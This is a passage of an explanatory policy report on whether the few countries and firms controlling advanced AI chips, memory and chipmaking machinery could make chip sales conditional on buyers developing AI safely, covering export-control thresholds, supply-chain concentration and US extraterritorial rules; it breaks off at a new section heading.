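# AI chip supply and safety conditions: whether a few countries and firms can set terms for chip importers

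## What does it mean to attach safety conditions to AI chips?

A safety condition on AI chips is a term of sale that requires the buyer to develop or use AI more safely, for example by testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such terms attract interest because a small group of firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supplies the most advanced AI chips and the memory and machinery needed to make them, and the developers of the most capable AI models need thousands of these chips. In principle, the suppliers could sell only to buyers who accept safety rules, or their governments could require them to do so. Governments already attach conditions to chip exports, but the American ones mostly serve US national security, and a buyer could meet them while developing AI carelessly.

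### What the chips do, and how a licence works

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Nearly all of its work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which the H100 can do several hundred trillion times a second. During training, a model works through vast amounts of data while the chip's arithmetic adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic but far less of it per use.

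Training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) takes more of this arithmetic than any single chip could do in a lifetime. In 2023 a US executive order told developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a size that no publicly known model had reached by early 2024. One H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, such as Amazon's cloud business had announced by early 2024, would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain that speed for weeks.

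Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or so, and developers made up most of the difference by using larger clusters of chips. A few dozen chips may be enough to run a single copy of a trained model (inference), although a popular service needs thousands. Control over chips therefore gives much more control over the training of large models than over small-scale use of existing ones.

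An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. Officials review each exporter's application under a standing policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, an exporter of the most advanced chips must state their total computing performance and attach a purchase order, and the bureau will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Officials can also require promises from the buyer as a condition of approval.

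That works only where a sale needs a licence. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed one to sell advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to sell them anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other states. A new rule then added five countries, as well as data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to those companies. Most other sales still need no licence. Imposing a safety condition on those buyers would require either a wider licence requirement or another mechanism, such as the chipmaker's sales contract.

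### Counting chips in TPP

US rules put many of their limits in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

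NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote in its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and the speed is half as high without it. The legal definition counts only the slower, "dense" rate, so the H100's TPP is calculated from 1,979 rather than 3,958. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the dense speed halves to 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 also gives 15,832. The two scores match because multiplying by bit length offsets the chip's higher speed on shorter numbers.

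With that figure, limits in TPP turn into numbers of chips:

| Limit in TPP | What it applies to | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | A single chip: enough by itself to meet the performance test for the most tightly controlled class | 0.3 |
| 21,000 | A single chip: sales to China below this level can get case-by-case review (January 2026) | 1.3 |
| 12 million | Remote computing power that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies from China and certain other countries; above this, chips for the site need a licence (November 2026) | about 760 |
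| 26.9 million | Yearly shipments to one recipient under a former exception from licensing | about 1,700 |

The 21,000 limit comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and the yearly allowance from its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. The 12 million limit appears in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an account of the November rule by the law firm Holland & Knight. That rule also abolished the allowance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the 12 million limit equals about 750 H100s, close to the figure in the table. Running at full speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits.

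TPP is still a rough measure because it covers peak arithmetic performance but not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with neighbouring chips. Both matter a great deal when thousands of chips work on one model. American regulators have recognised this, and their January 2026 rule pairs its TPP limit with a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

### Why chips and not something else

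Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of computing hardware in AI governance in 2018, but the general case for governing AI through compute comes from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its nineteen authors, some of them then at OpenAI, disagreed about which policies, if any, would be desirable, but they agreed that compute has four useful properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rated compute "high" on all four, and rated none of the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and human talent) "high" on any. These ratings are the authors' judgement, but they give concrete reasons for them.

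Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. The 20,000-chip cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings for such machines can cover several football fields. An operator could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector who finds a data centre would still know little about what runs there, since most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

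Chips are excludable because they are physical. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The power to exclude belongs to whoever possesses the chip. Before delivery that is the supplier, and afterwards it is the buyer or a cloud company that rents the chip out by the hour. A supplier that wants a condition to last beyond delivery therefore needs some other leverage over the buyer, such as the ability to refuse the next order.

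Regulators can count chips and look up their specifications, which makes compute quantifiable, unlike a research team's talent. But compute is an input, and Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same hardware, and some specialised models could be dangerous even with very little compute.

The other properties are effective because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The authors warn that this concentration could change.

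They also had a reason for acting before a finished model exists. Regulators would struggle to find every use of a trained model, because people can copy it, steal it or run it on modest equipment. A large training run is easier to find. This suggests that a safety condition is much more likely to work if it places duties on those who train frontier models than if it tries to reach everyone who later uses one.

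### Security conditions and safety conditions

A licence can carry conditions with different aims. A *security condition* is meant to stop chips, models or secrets from reaching an adversary. A *safety condition* requires the buyer to develop or use AI more safely.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China contains clear examples of security conditions. The receiving company must screen its customers so that no barred party gets unauthorised remote access to the chips, and the application must list the physical security measures at the site. (Remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).)

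*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that developers test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone engineer a pathogen, before deploying them. It also proposes that each member state regulate its own frontier developers to a common standard or lose access to the chips. Because this second condition applies to governments rather than companies, a careful company could lose its chip supply if its parliament failed to pass a law.

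Safety and security conditions have different aims, and an operator can meet one set without meeting the other. A data centre with good guards, thoroughly screened customers and every chip accounted for meets the security conditions, but an approved customer may still train and release a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. A laboratory that tests everything would meet the safety conditions, but it would fail the security conditions if it rented its spare chips to a weapons programme under embargo. The two aims overlap in places. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them from both rivals and people who would strip out the safeguards.

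American chip controls began as national security measures. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said its purpose was to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies for modernising its military. Its reasoning treats AI models as aids to weapons design and surveillance, and does not consider how carefully a buyer develops them. The November 2026 rule continues this approach. It requires overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, among others, to identify their end users, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Strict chip controls are therefore good evidence that a government can attach conditions to chips, but weak evidence that doing so can make anybody's AI safer.

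Compliance with safety conditions is also harder to check than compliance with security conditions. An inspector enforcing a security condition mainly needs to know where the chips are and who is using them, while one enforcing a safety condition needs to know what the chips are computing and what the developer did with the result. O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether states can verify such commitments at a cost they would accept.

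### The claim and its five premises

The claim under test is that a few countries and firms can use their hold on AI chips to make importers develop AI more safely. It depends on five premises:

1. A few suppliers control the most advanced AI chips.
2. Those suppliers are able to withhold chips from a buyer who refuses the terms.
3. The buyer cannot replace the chips in time, whether by making its own, smuggling them or renting someone else's.
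4. Somebody can check whether the buyer complies.
5. The suppliers stay united.

The claim depends on all five premises, and strong support for one does not make up for the failure of another. Even a supplier with a perfect monopoly could not enforce its conditions if nobody could tell whether the buyer ran the tests. Perfect inspections would not help either if a rival supplier offered equally good chips without them. The claim can also be doubtful when each premise is fairly likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all five held would be only about one in three.

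Each premise can also be partly true, so the argument fails only if one of them fails badly enough. A few hundred smuggled chips would hardly matter to a condition on frontier training, but 20,000 might defeat it. An inspection system that misses small experiments could still be good enough if it reliably catches the largest training runs. The meaning of "in time" also depends on how long the condition is supposed to last. A buyer who needs ten years to build a chip industry is in a weak position if the condition concerns next year's models, but a much stronger one if the suppliers hope to keep it in force for decades.

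The premises are not really independent either. A supplier has less reason to keep refusing sales to customers who are turning to other sources, so a failure to prevent replacement would strain the suppliers' unity. Withholding chips also gives buyers a reason to develop their own. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. When they wrote, some observers feared that American controls were speeding up China's development of its own chips, while others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls of October 2022.

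## Who controls each step of making an AI chip?

We can check the first premise, that a few suppliers control the most advanced AI chips, by following Nvidia's B300 through production. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia designs it in California with mostly American software. TSMC makes the processor with machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, on silicon wafers that come largely from Japan. South Korean companies supply most of the memory that such chips need, and Taiwanese companies assemble most of the servers.

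### Designing the chip

The B300 has 208 billion transistors (tiny electrical switches) on two pieces of silicon that work as one processor. No engineer could place them all by hand, so designers use software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout and then checks the layout for faults. The leading suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the United States' share of the market at 96 per cent, using industry data from about 2021. A newcomer's software would have to reproduce the rules of TSMC's manufacturing process exactly, because an error may not appear until after months of production.

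Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. Nvidia's GB300 servers combine B300s with a general-purpose processor that uses blocks from Arm, a Japanese-owned British company. Arm held 43 per cent of the market for such blocks and American companies held 52 per cent, according to Lin. Lin doubts that leadership in design would give lasting control, because software and designs are easier to transfer than machines. Companies in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe already design logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data.

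Nvidia's market share depends on which chips count as competitors. The credit insurer Atradius puts it at more than 80 per cent of data-centre GPU design in *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI. The figure excludes Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which do the same work but are not GPUs. This is a large omission, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

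Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by dividing each one's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. By this measure, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold or deployed the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026. Most of Epoch's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

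Kim Dong-won of KB Securities expects Nvidia to account for 38 per cent of world demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, Google for 37 per cent and AMD for 13 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. This is one analyst's forecast, and some chips need more memory than others, but it suggests that Nvidia's position among chip designers is much weaker than "over 80 per cent" implies, especially if Google sells more TPUs to other companies. If Nvidia alone imposed a safety condition, buyers could switch to its competitors.

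Software is largely what keeps other designers from catching up with Nvidia. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform since 2007, and moving them to another chip takes work. Google and Amazon can take on that work because they run huge numbers of their own chips, but smaller buyers often cannot.

### The machines in a chip factory

A chip factory, or fab, builds a processor in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on the coating with light, and carve the pattern into the film. They then clean the wafer and repeat the process. A wafer of advanced chips goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months.

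Separate industries supply the machines for these steps, and most of the industries are small. Lin's figures, which again date from about 2021, include:

| Equipment | Its job | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma deposition tools | Lay down thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
| Rapid thermal processing tools | Heat the wafer briefly to change its materials | Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco (US), 90% |
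| Advanced photomasks | Carry the pattern to be printed | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% |
| Resist processing tools | Apply the light-sensitive coating | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
| Conductor etching tools | Carve conducting layers | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 84% |
| Dielectric etching tools | Carve insulating layers | Tokyo Electron (Japan), 60%; Lam Research (US), 36% |

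The Netherlands hardly appears in this list, although most discussion of chip machinery is about ASML. The United States and Japan each supply tools that an advanced fab cannot do without. However, a toolmaker's owner can be in a different country from its headquarters. Mattson is based in California, but an investment company owned by the city of Beijing bought it in 2016.

Toolmakers are hard to displace because a fab tunes its process around particular machines. Replacing one etching tool may mean adjusting dozens of other steps and testing the results for months. China's AMEC has nonetheless sold TSMC etching tools for its 7- and 5-nanometre processes, though not for the finest features. A newcomer can therefore enter the market by selling tools for less demanding steps.

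### Why nobody else makes EUV machines

Lithography, the printing step, sets the limit on how small a chip's features can be. That limit follows approximately from a formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's technique and has a physical minimum of 0.25 for a single exposure. The best machines of the older type use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have a smaller aperture of 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with the same k they can print features of about 12 nanometres.

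A chipmaker can get finer patterns from DUV by printing one layer in several exposures. This takes longer, and each extra exposure adds a risk of misaligning the pattern. China's SMIC reportedly made 7-nanometre chips this way. (Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) TSMC makes the B300 on a version of its 4-nanometre process, which uses EUV for the most demanding layers.

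An EUV machine makes its light from tin because no ordinary lamp or laser produces enough light at 13.5 nanometres. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber. A laser flattens each droplet with one pulse, then hits it with a stronger pulse that turns it into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light.

Air absorbs this light, so its whole path has to be in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon but reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections, about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) remains. The photomask is also a mirror and carries the circuit pattern at four times its final size. More mirrors shrink the pattern onto the wafer, while the mask and the wafer move in step to within a few nanometres.

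The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, and nobody else makes comparable ones for production machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and the laser comes from another German company, Trumpf. ASML is a Dutch company, but its monopoly depends on factories in Germany and the United States.

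ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, worked on EUV and gave up. ASML carried on with help from its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which bought shares in the company in 2012 and contributed to its research. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not start volume production with EUV until about 2018. A competitor starting today could learn from published research and ASML's mistakes, but it would still need a light source, mirrors and moving stages that all work together, and a chipmaker willing to test unreliable machines for years.

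IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) confirms that ASML is still the only manufacturer of EUV machines. ASML sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's third-quarter equipment sales, all of it older technology because the Dutch government has never licensed an EUV machine for China.

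### Wafers, chemicals and fabrication

Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make roughly half of the world's silicon wafers. Most of the rest come from GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Japanese companies also dominate photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings, for EUV. A fund backed by the Japanese government has owned JSR, one of the leading photoresist makers, since 2024. Wafers and photoresists cost little compared with the chips, but a trace of the wrong metal can ruin a batch, so chipmakers are slow to approve new suppliers.

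TSMC then turns wafers into processors. People often confuse its shares of different markets, quoting the same number for contract chipmaking overall, the most advanced chips and AI chips.

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 per cent for all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for cars and washing machines. Counterpoint Research (2026), which defines the market somewhat differently, puts it at 73 per cent for the same quarter. Counterpoint's figure rose to 75 per cent in the third quarter, according to Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). These shares are a poor guide to who can make an AI processor. Samsung and SMIC have similar shares in TrendForce's figures, at 5.9 and 5.4 per cent, but Samsung has EUV machines and a 2-nanometre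 process, and SMIC has neither.

TSMC's share of advanced chips must be higher than its share of all foundry revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, chips at 7 nanometres and below brought in 79 per cent of its wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Applying that percentage to the previous quarter's revenue of $40.2 billion gives about $32 billion. Samsung and SMIC together earned about $6.3 billion from chips of every kind. Even if all of that had come from advanced chips, TSMC would have had about 83 per cent of the three companies' advanced-chip revenue, which is a rough minimum for its share. This calculation leaves out Intel, which mostly makes chips of its own design.

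TSMC makes the main AI processors of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Because these competitors depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC's control over the supply would hardly change if Google gained half of Nvidia's customers. Huawei is the exception. US restrictions bar it from using TSMC, so it relies on SMIC to make its Ascend chips.

The price of a factory keeps most companies out. A single fab that TSMC is considering in Texas would cost $22.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). But TSMC's advantage is largely that it knows how to make a new process work reliably in huge volumes, which competitors cannot buy from ASML. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's share of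 foundry revenue still fell. Counterpoint Research says that Samsung must improve its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, to win more advanced orders.

### Memory, packaging and servers

A processor is idle whenever it waits for data, so the B300 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around it. Each stack has up to twelve thin memory chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack, which makes HBM much harder to manufacture than ordinary memory.

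Only three companies have a measurable share of the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent. (The total is 101 because of rounding.) SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American but makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. The Chinese company CXMT had 10 per cent of revenue in DRAM, the broader class of memory to which HBM belongs, up from 4 per cent a year earlier, but it does not appear in the HBM figures.

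The established companies can overtake each other quickly. Samsung's share of HBM rose from 15 to 33 per cent in a year. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung then passed SK hynix in the third quarter, with revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so it is less reliable than a company report. Kwon also reports that signal problems in HBM4, SK hynix's newest generation, delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK hynix is the most experienced manufacturer, so a new one should expect delays of years rather than months.

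The finished processor and memory still have to be packaged into one unit. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), machines place them side by side on a thin layer with extremely fine wiring and mount the assembly on a larger base. The fine wiring is needed because ordinary circuit boards cannot carry enough connections between the parts. A fault at this stage may waste two good processors and eight good stacks of memory, so customers tend to stay with a packager that has a record of high yields. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, and the Taiwanese company ASE and the American company Amkor do parts of it.

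Packaging is more important to AI chips than its share of industry output suggests. A B300 can't be used without CoWoS or something equivalent, and Counterpoint Research described advanced packaging as being in tight supply in mid-2026. Yet Taiwan's packaging companies produced NT$178.5 billion worth of output in the third quarter of 2026, about a ninth of the NT$1,616.5 billion from its foundries, according to UDN's *台灣半導體產值今年挑戰9.76兆元 估成長49.7%* (2026). The packaging figure covers all kinds of chips, and TSMC's own packaging is probably counted in the foundry total.

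Server assembly is the least exclusive step. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, build many of the racks that link 72 B300s, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. The racks need liquid cooling and careful testing, but other electronics manufacturers could learn this work much sooner than chipmaking. Assembly is therefore more useful for counting chips than for withholding them. Customs data help little with the counting because, according to Atradius, Taiwan and the United States record the same GPU shipments under different product codes.

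### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

For EUV machines the calculation is trivial, because ASML's share of 100 per cent gives 10,000. For HBM in the second quarter of 2026 it is:

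50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

That is about as concentrated as a market with two and a half equal companies. A year earlier the shares were 64, 21 and 15 per cent, for a score of 4,762, so competition has increased.

For a government that wants to set export conditions, concentration by country matters more than concentration by company. If SK hynix and Samsung are counted together as South Korea, with a combined share of 83 per cent, the HBM index becomes 83² + 18² = 7,213. This figure doesn't change when Samsung takes market share from SK hynix. Such a shift matters to Nvidia, which can bargain with two suppliers, but the South Korean government could bind both.

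The index can mislead because it does not measure how long a replacement takes. In Lin's data, Japan had 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, the devices that move wafers around a fab. That share alone gives an index of 7,744 by country, higher than for HBM. But wafer handlers are relatively simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them. Losing access to Japanese wafer handlers would cause a buyer difficulty for a year or two, while replacing EUV machines might take more than a decade, judging by the twelve years between ASML's first prototypes and volume production.

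The index also omits spare capacity. Of the three HBM suppliers, Samsung has effectively sold out its supply for 2027, and SK hynix has committed more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term contracts, the Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Contract volumes can change if demand falls. Counterpoint Research expects the major new factories to start production only in 2028, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). For the next year or so, a buyer who lost one supplier could therefore find the other two unable to make up the shortfall, even if they were willing.

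### New plants in Arizona, Japan and Europe

TSMC is now building some of its most advanced capacity outside Taiwan. It announced its Phoenix project in 2020 as a $12 billion investment, and the first fab began volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). That fab uses the 4-nanometre generation and makes chips in Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B300. The second fab should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has expanded its plans for the site to ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre.

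President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC has pledged $265 billion in total but has no timeline for spending it. For now, one working fab and a second where TSMC is installing equipment are much better evidence of what Arizona can supply than the size of the pledge.

The Arizona plant also depends on the same Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals as plants in Taiwan, and a Blackwell processor made there still needs memory that comes mostly from South Korea. In 2025 the finished wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until the planned packaging plants or Amkor's Arizona plant can do that work in volume, an interruption in Taiwan would keep most American-made processors from being made into usable AI chips.

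TSMC's Arizona factory is directly subject to American law and would be safer than its factories in Taiwan in a war over the island. It does not add an independent supplier, because TSMC owns it. Intel comes closer to being one, since it makes its Panther Lake processors in Arizona on its own 2-nanometre-class technology, but it has yet to win AI chip orders on anything like TSMC's scale.

Japan and Europe have moved less far, and at the end of 2026 neither makes processors like the B300 in volume. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, has made older types of chips for cars and cameras since the end of 2024. Rapidus, which has heavy support from the Japanese government, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. TSMC is also building a fab for older types of chips in Dresden, Germany, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. Intel has used EUV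 in Ireland since 2023 for its own processors, but in 2025 it cancelled a much larger project in Magdeburg, Germany.

### What China supplies

China is weak in most of the steps above but strong in some raw materials. The US Geological Survey estimated that China produced about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2024. That year China also mined about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes). Its share of refining is even larger, at 91 per cent for the rare earths used in magnets, according to the International Energy Agency.

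Little of this material ends up in the B300's processor, which is mostly silicon. Gallium goes into other chips, including some that convert power in data centres. Rare earths are used in the magnets of the motors that position wafers, in polishing compounds and in the protective coatings inside etching machines. A shortage would therefore affect chipmaking mostly through equipment and supporting parts, and stockpiles could delay the effect.

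Countries other than China also control some raw materials. Russia and South Africa account for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of palladium, a metal used in chip packaging, while Germany, the United States and Japan lead in high-purity silicon, according to Atradius.

Atradius counts only $48 billion in world exports of AI-related raw materials and chemicals in 2024, compared with $2.4 trillion for chips and other intermediate goods. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and other countries stopped extracting it mainly because Chinese producers were cheaper. They know how to start again, but would need new plants and buyers willing to pay more. China's position is therefore easier to erode than ASML's, but a new refinery could take years to open, too late to help a fab that runs out of a material next month.

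## How does control of one step become power over buyers?

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives the Dutch government power over chipmakers only if the government can tell ASML where to sell. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a general theory of this kind of power. It argues that economic networks tend to run through a few hubs. Companies join the hub that others already use, and its operator learns from the extra business, which attracts still more companies. Nobody plans this as a tool of foreign policy, but a state that can give orders to the hub's operator may use it as one. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

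One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, an organisation near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. Its users grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over such a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or learn about them from the traffic passing through it (the "panopticon effect").

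A state has that authority only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can direct it. The United States and its European allies had both for SWIFT, as long as they agreed. The United States could make American internet companies hand over information, but no US institution could order them to disconnect other countries. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to act together.

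Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI chips fairly well, though they mention supply chains only in passing. TSMC and ASML gained their positions largely by learning from each generation of work, and licensing gives a government information about buyers as well as the power to refuse them. The theory also allows for countries to escape this kind of control. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless.

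### American law and its reach abroad

The main American power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the president control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and people who wilfully break them face up to 20 years in prison. Safety conditions would be a new use of the Act, but it does not obviously rule them out. Its broad purposes are national security and foreign policy, and an administration could argue that a foreign model capable of helping someone engineer a pathogen threatens national security.

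BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines for China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it reached what would now be a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and sold them legally in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and revised the machine controls in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

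The 2023 rules also introduced the licence requirement based on where a company is headquartered, which covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany but not a German company there. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. BIS reaches foreign-made goods partly through the *de minimis* rule, which depends on how much controlled American content a product contains:

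American share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the product

For most destinations, a foreign product falls under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. A $50 million Dutch machine with $8 million of these parts has a share of 16 per cent, so it would normally be exempt. But BIS can lower the threshold. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study of the Dutch case by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how BIS did this in October 2023 for some of ASML's older DUV machines. If the machines were going to advanced chip factories, the threshold was zero, so a single controlled American part brought them under American rules.

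The foreign direct product rule can cover a chip with no American parts if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory came from such technology. Nearly every advanced fab has American tools, so the rule reaches nearly every advanced chip. In 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips for Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer, and TSMC stopped supplying it within months. When BIS blacklisted two more Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023, foundries needed an American licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

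BIS has since widened the rule's reach, adding two more foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The version for AI chips applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip under American jurisdiction does not always need a licence, but BIS can require one for a new country or use without first establishing a new basis for jurisdiction.

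TSMC obeys mainly because the United States could cut it off from American tools, spare parts and design software. Its fabs could not run normally for long without them, so losing them would hurt TSMC far more than a fine.

### Who could stop one sale?

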